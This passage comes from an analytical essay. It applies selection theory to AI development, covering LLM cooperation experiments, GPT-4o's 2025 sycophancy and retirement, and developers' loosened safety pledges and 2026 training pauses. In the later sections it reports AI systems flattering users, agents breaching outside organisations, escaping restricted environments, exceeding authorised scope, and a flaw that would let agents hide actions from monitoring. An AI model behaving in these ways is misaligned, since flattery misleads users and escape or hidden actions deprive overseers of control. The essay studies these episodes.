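The five Claude runs were, in effect, five isolated groups. In the three where cooperation grew, agents gave away 50% to 54% of their resources in the first generation, and in the two where it failed, they gave 44% and 47%. Small initial differences between groups therefore seem to have grown into large ones, which selection between groups requires. But Vallinder and Hughes did not measure selection between groups, because no group could expand at another's expense.

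### When groups compete

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing two levels of selection. In its game, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. The pool must reach 120 units, so a fair share is 20 units per player, or 2 per round. If the pool falls short, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p. Five models played the game in various combinations, including 1,500 games in which two models filled the six places between them.

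Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always paid exactly its fair share. Qwen3-235B usually paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Suppose one such Qwen player joins five Geminis when p is 0.9. The pool reaches 118, 2 short of the target. Qwen has 22 units left and each Gemini has 20, but the risk of catastrophe reduces their expected payoffs to 2.2 and 2.0. If Qwen had paid the last 2 units, all six would have kept 20. Paying would have raised Qwen's own payoff by 17.8 and each Gemini's by 18, so it would have been weakly altruistic. By not paying, Qwen does much worse than it could have but still better than the others in its group.

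Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from these games to calculate which model would spread if agents tended to copy others that earned more. If the whole population is one group of six, selection favours Qwen. When p is 0.9, the models that selection favours reach the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% when each model is equally likely. In a population of 30 that forms groups at random, selection favours Gemini at moderate and high risk, because Qwen players also lose out from the failures they cause. At low risk, it favours Qwen in both populations.

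This agrees with the biological result that weak altruism can spread when groups form at random. However, it comes from a calculation rather than a live experiment, and it changes when selection is weak or when one of the five models is left out. Huynh and colleagues also do not separate the effects of selection within groups from those of selection between groups.

Group size also mattered in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), where simulated users copied the model and general attitude of more successful peers. Selfish strategies won in groups of 64, but groups of four preserved some cooperation in two of three games. Chance alone can explain why smaller groups help. If agents form groups at random, about a quarter of the variation in their behaviour lies between groups of four but only 1.6% between groups of 64, so selection between large groups has very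 little variation to act on.

Selfish agents can also lose without competition between groups. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) placed agents with different moral outlooks in a simulated hunter-gatherer society. Across 20 runs, selfish agents did badly because survival depended heavily on mutual help. An experiment's rules therefore partly determine whether it finds a conflict between levels of selection.

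Rivalry between teams can change behaviour without any selection. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) put agents into two teams of three to play repeated prisoner's dilemma games. No team grew, shrank or passed anything on to a successor. Two of the three models tested cooperated most when they played both teammates and rivals and team scores counted. The third, Cogito, was especially cooperative when it played only rivals. But Tonini and Galke told the agents whether to maximise their own score, their team's or both, so some of the difference may come from these instructions.

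Huynh and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Luis Celiktemel and colleagues, *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents*. According to Huynh and colleagues, prompts collapsed into defection under selection on individual agents but stayed prosocial under selection on groups. This resembles Muir's results from selecting whole cages of hens.

### Measuring both levels in one experiment

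None of the other experiments reports how much of a change came from selection within groups and how much from selection between them. One could measure both by adding companies to Pilgrim's market. Suppose ten companies have ten agents each, and every agent pays for its own tokens. Customers check some of the answers and give more work to companies that make fewer mistakes, and each company divides its work equally among its agents. An accurate agent then pays for all the extra tokens that careful work requires but shares the resulting business with nine others. Agents that spend less on tokens would tend to replace accurate ones within each company, even though companies with more accurate agents would tend to grow faster.

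To apply the Price equation, the experimenters would need four records for each agent: its company, its parent, its number of copies and its accuracy on a standard set of problems. An agent's fitness would be the number of its descendants in the next round, counting the agent itself if it survives. The equation would then separate between-company from within-company selection, as it did for developers A and B. Comparing each copy with its parent on the same problems would measure transmission change directly, including any copying bias. Pilgrim and colleagues have published their prompts and transcripts and traced each agent's descent, so a similar calculation for a single market may already be possible.

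The market would have to run in four versions: with selection at both levels, only within companies, only between companies, and at neither level. To remove selection between companies, the experiment would keep every company the same size whatever its customers thought. To remove selection within companies, it would have each company choose at random which agents to drop and which to copy. Comparing the versions would test causes, which the Price equation alone can't do. For instance, if accuracy fell only when companies copied their most profitable agents, selection within companies would be the cause.

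Each complete market would count as one observation, because agents in the same market share ancestors and customers. Ten runs of each version would match Pilgrim's design but might not be enough to detect small effects, since even a 29-point rise in accuracy was uncertain with ten runs.

The experimenters could also vary the prompts each company starts with. Only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy would be between companies if each drew its ten prompts at random, but nearly all of it would be if each started with ten copies of a single prompt. The experimenters could then vary the share of answers that customers check, to find how much checking is needed for competition between companies to stop accuracy from falling.

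## Users who prefer models their developers did not intend

Users can push AI models towards accuracy only if they reward accuracy. In April 2025, users' ratings instead helped push ChatGPT towards sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and agree with them too readily. Its developer, OpenAI, had ruled this out in the Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models. Under these rules, the assistant should help users and "not flatter them or agree with them all the time" (quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, 2025).

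### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It later concluded that this and other changes had weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not isolate the cause, but its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have made the model more sycophantic.

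OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new version looked good, and the small number of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the version because of the users' response, and later called that decision wrong.

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had decided that the model was not behaving as intended, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

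Later reporting casts doubt on that remedy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Of the several candidate versions that reached A/B tests, the most successful was known internally as HH. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. They gave no figures, but daily return is a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, and it also favoured HH. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction would therefore help only if OpenAI measured satisfaction by something other than return visits.

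The accounts also differ on what OpenAI knew. The company wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some had been more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that, before the release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's manner had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI overruled a specific warning about sycophancy.

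The rollback did not remove the problem entirely. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March, to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. But GG was one of the last couple of updates, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said were too sycophantic.

Users' own visits did little to spread HH directly. Suppose 1% of users receive a test version that flatters them in 60% of its answers, while everyone else receives a version that flatters them in 40%. If the test group returns 5% more often, the share of flattering answers across the service rises by about 0.01 percentage points. If the company then gives everyone the test version, the share rises by almost 20 points. In April 2025 OpenAI did the selecting, as a breeder does, using a criterion that users supplied.

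OpenAI's measurements also had a gap like the one in commercial hen breeding, where farmers tested each bird alone and missed its effect on cage-mates. A thumbs-up records whether an answer pleased the user, but not how it affected other people, such as a sister or colleague the user was quarrelling with.

### What flattering advice does

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases cannot show how often such crises happen or how many would have happened without ChatGPT, so experiments are better evidence of how flattery affects ordinary users.

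Cheng, Lee and colleagues report in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026) that 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. This figure appears to be a difference in percentage points rather than a relative increase. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' average was reported as 48% higher. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, even the least affirming model was 38 percentage points above the human rate, so the average gap must also be in percentage points. That puts the models at about 87%, more than twice the human rate.

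The other two sets of questions covered harder cases. One contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The second contained 6,560 descriptions of potentially harmful acts, such as forging a signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them. These rates exclude answers that took no clear side. For a typical model, only 885 of the answers to the 3,027 general requests took a clear side.

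Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person the Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds of chat. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy on seven-point scales, with 95% confidence intervals.

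| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
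| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | +0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | +0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
| Intention to return | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. Part of this harm falls on the other person, who did not choose the model, so it is an externality.

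The endorsement affected how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, while a warm, human-sounding style made no significant difference to either. A developer might therefore be able to keep a friendly tone without telling people they are right when they are not.

The live chat was the most realistic experiment and had the smallest effects on people's judgment, about half the size of those in the experiment that varied tone. Some live chat participants may have been in the right, in which case greater confidence did them no harm. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem, but Cheng and colleagues chose ones in which GPT-4o had sided with the writer against the forum. That choice would inflate an estimate of how often models flatter people, but it does not bias a comparison between participants who read different replies to the same conflict.

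Cheng and colleagues acknowledge further limits. They compared endorsement only with disapproval, leaving out a neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as agreement. Some of the measured preference may therefore be a dislike of criticism. The forum's members may also have unusual standards, although the results were similar with other human judges. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter *Science* later published in response, accepts that the experiments establish that how developers shape a model affects how people then behave.

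The experiments measured people's intentions after a single interaction. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, but their participants never chose between two products or came back a week later. The New York Times account of HH does concern actual return visits, but it relies on employees' recollections and covers only one company.

### Votes between two answers

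Visitors to public ranking sites such as LMArena compare two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. OpenAI's A/B tests include similar side-by-side comparisons, so HH's success suggests that a flattering model could also do well in a public vote. Georgetown Law's brief cites a 2023 study in which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used 266 common misconceptions to test preference models, which predict the answers people will favour. These models sometimes rated a persuasive answer that endorsed a misconception above a correct one.

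A modest advantage in votes can affect a ranking. El and Zou's retrained Llama won 56% of the comparisons that real people judged. On the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, a 56% win rate against an opponent corresponds to a lead of about 42 points. But the retrained model also misrepresented products slightly more often, and voters could have penalised a false claim only if they knew it was false.

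How much flattery improves a model's rank depends on what visitors ask. Visitors can test an answer to a programming problem by running the code, but they have no such check on an answer about a quarrel. Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues often described flattering models as objective or honest.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the older model for paying customers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks; some did both. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show why some people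 objected but not how many ChatGPT users agreed.

OpenAI kept GPT-4o available but limited its use. In September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to a model other than the one the user had selected. In November a member of OpenAI's technical staff wrote in a since-deleted X post that GPT-4o was insufficiently aligned, meaning that its behaviour fell short of what its developers intended, and that they hoped it would die soon. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts both episodes and analyses 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026.

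Of the posts in Wu's sample that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its answers, and another 29% appealed to users' rights. Users who wanted to keep the model were therefore not always seeking flattery. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) disputes these users' common complaint that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. It also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. If so, users' attachment helps keep a model in use even when its developer wants to replace it.

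OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated that this was about 100,000 people, assuming ChatGPT had 100 million daily users. The New York Times had described hundreds of millions of daily users in 2025, and 0.1% of that would be several hundred thousand people.

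The 0.1% figure is weak evidence of what users preferred. Only paying customers could choose GPT-4o, they had to select it instead of the default, and ChatGPT could still switch them to another model during a conversation. A fairer test would have offered both models to everyone on equal terms.

Protests had saved GPT-4o once, but a second round did not stop OpenAI from retiring it in February. An online petition gathered more than 20,000 signatures, and some users in China wrote to OpenAI's investors, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives April 3 as the end date for the last exception, which covered business and education customers.

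Yet GPT-4o's successors kept some of what users liked about it. OpenAI said that these users' feedback had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered friendlier styles and a control for warmth. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but altered later models to resemble it in some respects, which is transmission change in the terms of the Price equation.

Software developers could still reach GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets other programs use its models, and some users built their own versions that way. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access ends on January 14, 2027. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese report on the campaign, describes how a supporter proposed in October 2026 that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. If it did, anyone could copy and retrain GPT-4o, and OpenAI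 would no longer decide which versions survived.

### Companion apps

Companion apps sell the kind of attachment that OpenAI says it did not set out to create. Replika, which lets people create an AI friend, used OpenAI's technology in 2020. Many users fell in love with their companions, according to Replika's former head of AI. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distressed users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's staff disagreed about whether to keep supplying the app, and the two companies eventually stopped working together.

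In 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play. Research that Lai reviews found that users experienced the change as the death of their companion and accused the company of betrayal. After the Soulmate app closed, some users tried to recreate their companion's personality on a different service. A trait can therefore outlast its original product because users can copy it.

Attachment can also benefit people. Wu cites interviews with 18 Replika users who found their relationships with the chatbot rewarding. But a month-long study of 981 ChatGPT users by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that, on average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. It is unclear whether heavy use caused these outcomes, because lonely people may use chatbots more. If heavy use makes people lonelier, companies that charge for continued use profit from the harm.

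### Three ways flattery can spread

Flattery can spread because users choose flattering products, because developers train on users' approval, or because developers want people to use their products more. These explanations are compatible but make different predictions.

| Explanation | How flattery increases | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Users choose flattering products | Flattering models gain users, even if no model changes | People who can switch freely move to the more flattering of two otherwise similar models |
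| Developers train on approval | Models become more flattering than their predecessors, even if nobody switches | Of two copies of a model, the one trained with users' ratings becomes more flattering |
| Developers want engagement | Developers keep or add flattery because it brings people back | A developer measures the flattery, knows that it raises use, and releases the model anyway |

A researcher with sycophancy scores and usage figures for each model could use the Price equation to separate the effect of users' choices (selection) from the effect of retraining (transmission change). The equation could not show why a developer had retrained a model. That would require internal records of decisions between a version that did better on a sycophancy test and one that drew more return visits.

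The April 2025 update is good evidence that training on approval contributes to flattery. OpenAI added the thumbs-up signal and concluded that it had probably amplified the problem, and the Times reports that the company's teams blamed the weight given to conversations that users liked. Georgetown Law points to another possible contributor, since OpenAI had reportedly cut the time and resources for safety testing that month. Those cuts would explain why nobody caught the flattery, but not what caused it.

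There is also evidence that developers want engagement. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure inside OpenAI. In October, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange", told staff that the safer GPT-5 was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI says it aims for healthy engagement and that people return because ChatGPT is useful. According to The Decoder, the former Microsoft manager Mikhail Parakhin said that developers there had deliberately trained a model to flatter after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities.

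If a developer wants the engagement that flattery brings, its intentions match users' choices, and the conflict is instead between the company's growth and the welfare of its users and the people around them. OpenAI fits this description only in part. It withdrew HH within days, although test users had returned to it more often, and GPT-5 was less validating than the model it replaced. But the public had ridiculed HH, so a company interested only in growth might also have withdrawn it. OpenAI's staff also disagreed among themselves, so it is hard to attribute a single intention to the company.

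The evidence that users choose products for their flattery is weaker, because it is mostly stated intentions and protests. In Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*, the economist Tyler Cowen accepts that consumers' choices push models towards sycophancy as well as usefulness. He considers this pressure relatively benign and worries more about what armed forces will select for. However, a customer's satisfaction is poor evidence of a good outcome if the advice pleased them by discouraging an apology.

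The best remedy also depends on which explanation is right. If models flatter users because they were trained on approval, a developer can correct this with better tests and reward signals. If developers want the engagement that flattery brings, better tests might only help them find how much flattery people will tolerate. If users leave for more flattering rivals, a developer that acts alone loses business, as careful developers do in the race models, so a rule for all developers would work better.

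### When flattery fails

Users don't always reward flattery. When OpenAI released HH to everyone, its most vocal users complained almost immediately that the model called them geniuses. In one widely mocked exchange, it wrote that a café serving soggy cereal had potential. Perhaps people enjoy moderate flattery but notice when it becomes absurd, or perhaps the users who complained differed from those in the test. It isn't clear that they left, so the episode is not evidence that OpenAI lost customers because of flattery.

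A developer can also reduce flattery and keep growing. OpenAI reported that 500 million people a week used ChatGPT in spring 2025, and the Times reported 800 million in November, three months after GPT-5 became the default. The switch to GPT-5 caused no collapse in use, despite the protests. However, part of the increase came before the switch, and the figures don't show how fast ChatGPT would have grown with a more flattering model.

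GPT-5 was also safer in some respects. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. OpenAI later let users make it friendlier. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say the tone of a later model, GPT-5.3 Instant, directly reflects users' feedback, so the company still adjusts its models to what users like.

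Sycophancy also varies widely between developers' models. On the Reddit posts where the forum's users judged the writer wrong, Gemini sided with the writer in 18% of cases, compared with 76% for DeepSeek and 79% for Qwen. Google has as much reason as its rivals to please users, so commercial pressure does not determine how much a model flatters them.

These figures are for models of the GPT-4o and GPT-5 generations, which newer models have since replaced. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test by 2022. After the April rollback, OpenAI promised to include such tests in its release process, but as of July 2025 Georgetown Law found no independent confirmation of OpenAI's fixes. Testing would also need to cover more than one conversation per person. According to The Decoder, Anthropic examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found that some had undermined users' ability to make their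 own decisions, and that users had at first rated such conversations favourably.

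## What developers did when safety cost them a lead

When a developer delays a model to make it safer, its rivals gain time to catch up. In the race models, developers give up precautions that slow them down if their rivals don't take them too, unless accidents are frequent enough to ruin developers who skip them. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI loosened some of their safety promises and cited competitors as a reason, but they also paused training and held models back.

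Whether such a decision was strongly altruistic, weakly altruistic or self-interested depends on what the company gave up and who benefited. A decision was self-interested if the company gained more than its rivals did. All these companies stayed in business, so their policy changes are transmission change rather than selection. They can show whether fear of falling behind changes what a developer does, but not whether careful developers shrink.

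### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's central promise, which was to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's scaling outran its safety procedures. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

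Anthropic dropped the commitment in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that total risk depends on every developer, so if one paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

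Anthropic now promises to delay a model only under conditions that depend on its competitors. These conditions apply to "highly capable" models, which the company provisionally defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

| Situation | Condition | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | Delay as needed to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
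| Competitors are careful | It has "strong evidence that all competitors" who have such a model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement on Anthropic's own, and Anthropic could adopt it at "comparable (or lower) effort or cost" | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

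Anthropic does not promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind. Pausing in that situation would be strongly altruistic, because Anthropic would lose business to a company that kept going, while the rest of the world shared any reduction in risk. When Anthropic is well ahead, delaying loses it revenue but not its position. Careful competitors make similar sacrifices to Anthropic's.

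If every developer adopted the condition about careful competitors, all of them might delay, or none might, because each would wait for evidence about the others before acting. In the race models, conditionally safe developers avoid this deadlock by acting safely in the first round.

Anthropic kept or added some demanding measures that don't depend on what rivals do. It promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, and to grade its progress toward them. But its plans fall short of what it recommends for the whole industry. Once AI can greatly accelerate AI research, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that not even teams backed by leading states could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's plan for that stage includes ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development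 and outside review of its risk reports. It says it cannot guarantee on its own that such advanced AI will be safe.

It is less certain that competition caused the change. Anthropic wrote that no developer had yet paused while careless rivals moved ahead, so it was preparing for a loss it had not suffered. An Anthropic insider who had pushed for the change wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The insider also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the policy was binding. On the online forum LessWrong, a commenter on the piece recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had said the policy was binding.

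Anthropic had also weakened promises before, without blaming rivals. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes a 2023 promise to define safety level four, including tests for early warning signs, before training a model that needed level three. In May 2025, the company released Claude Opus 4 with level-three protections but had not set out those tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated. That month, Anthropic also stopped requiring level-three security to withstand sophisticated insiders, saying the relevant threats didn't require it.

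These earlier changes suggest that a developer may drop a burdensome promise when the time comes to keep it, whatever its rivals are doing. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls competitive pressure an oversimplified but not wrong explanation of the 2026 change. He reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. If they are right, the damage extends beyond Anthropic, because developers that wait for evidence of one another's restraint need promises they can believe.

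### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI kept its requirements but reserved the right to loosen them. Its Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards that dangerous models need. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, the company wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It said that it would first meet four conditions:

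- "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed";
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
- assess that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

OpenAI can use this clause only after a rival has released something dangerous, whereas Anthropic withdrew its pledge in anticipation. The public acknowledgement should also let outsiders know when OpenAI has used the clause. An adjustment would be self-interested, since OpenAI would save the cost of a safeguard while other people bore any extra risk.

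The condition about overall risk is easier to meet for misuse than for accidents. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, a second source may add little risk. But a model that escapes from OpenAI's test environment creates a new danger, whatever rivals have released. If every company adopted the same clause, the least careful developer could lead all the others to lower their safeguards, though not quite to its own level.

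Fortune (2025) lists the clause among the criticisms of the updated framework. Another criticism is that OpenAI immediately stopped requiring tests of whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy, and made considering these risks voluntary. Like Anthropic in May 2025, OpenAI dropped a precaution without waiting for a rival to do so first.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tightened its requirements instead. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) that the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the framework's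 "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI restarted the largest run on August 28, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI said the stricter security had caused significant costs and delays to its research. Its expanded monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. Staff were expected to pause any activity that triggered a serious alert unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

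In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on October 1. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown ways to do so. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the exercise also exposed a flaw in Brotli, a compression tool used by many web systems. Brotli's maintainers released corrected versions after OpenAI reported the flaw.

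Reporting the Brotli flaw was probably weakly altruistic. OpenAI benefited from safer software, but so did rivals that use Brotli, without paying for the search.

The pauses look mostly self-interested. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and another breakout could have brought lawsuits, stricter regulation and lost customers. People outside the company, the likely victims, benefited too, but OpenAI had enough reason to stop without considering them. It isn't clear how much safer those people are. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not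 verified the fixes.

A pause in training doesn't immediately reduce sales, because customers keep using existing models. The company loses sales later, if its next model arrives after a rival's. None of these reports gives a figure for revenue or customers that OpenAI lost to rivals, so they can't show whether OpenAI ended up worse off.

The motives for other delays that autumn are just as mixed. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. An agent that exceeds its instructions endangers other people, but it is also a poor product, so OpenAI may have saved money by holding the model back. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He was arguing at the time that the industry didn't need to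 slow down together, and the delay helped his case. In its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks after its own models breached outside organisations during tests. As with OpenAI's pauses, preventing a repeat would protect both the company and its potential victims.

Anthropic went further in November, when it postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from that month to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company had also paused general releases of new frontier models and postponed the full internal use of one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said no safety incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if the company's progress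 on safety fell short.

The six-week delay was long by the industry's standards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. If the gap between American rivals is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it, and OpenAI's 11-day pause is about an eighth.

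Anthropic also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, mostly from training and running models, and began moving more than 100 others. They helped find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Much of this work protects Anthropic's own trade secrets, including its models' weights, so it is partly self-interested. The rest of the delay is a better candidate for strong altruism, because the company gave up time and sales while its rivals were free to continue.

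Anthropic's February policy may not have required the delay. METR found in November that AI assistance was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. That comes close to meeting the policy's definition of a highly capable model, although the policy uses the pace of 2018 to 2024 as its baseline. But if a rival was only a few months behind, Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that nobody else would soon build such a model. It seems to have delayed in roughly the situation where it had withdrawn its promise.

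### Why restraint can pay

The November delay would not be altruistic if Anthropic made up for what it lost in other ways. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes one way this could happen. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates tell them this, and that customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

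If Amodei is right, a careful developer can grow faster because it attracts better staff, so selection between developers favours safety. Once rivals copy its safety practices, the developer loses that advantage, but the rivals share the burden. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi worries that candidates may praise a practice because they think it will help them get hired at Anthropic. He also objects that Anthropic still has to race for capability, which encourages others to race too. Amodei accepts that a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also accelerates the whole field.

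Liability gives companies another reason for caution. Amodei argues that companies should pay for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care. OpenAI would have struggled to claim reasonable care if it had kept training unchanged after its agents attacked another company. But thezvi thinks liability is not enough on its own, because companies' incentives still don't match the public's.

Investors could also punish a company for slowing down. Anthropic went public in November, and its shares fell below their initial price of $83 in the week before Amodei announced the delay. On the morning of the announcement, they were up about 8%, at $98.85. Investors showed no sign of punishing the delay, but a few hours of trading are weak evidence, and other news may have moved the price.

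The timing of the pauses helps distinguish these motives. Both of OpenAI's followed incidents that threatened its reputation, whereas Anthropic's November delay, by Amodei's account, did not. However, Amodei announced the delay in an essay calling for new laws, and it made his argument more credible. He writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. thezvi agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that it sometimes has little choice.

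### Attempts to share the cost

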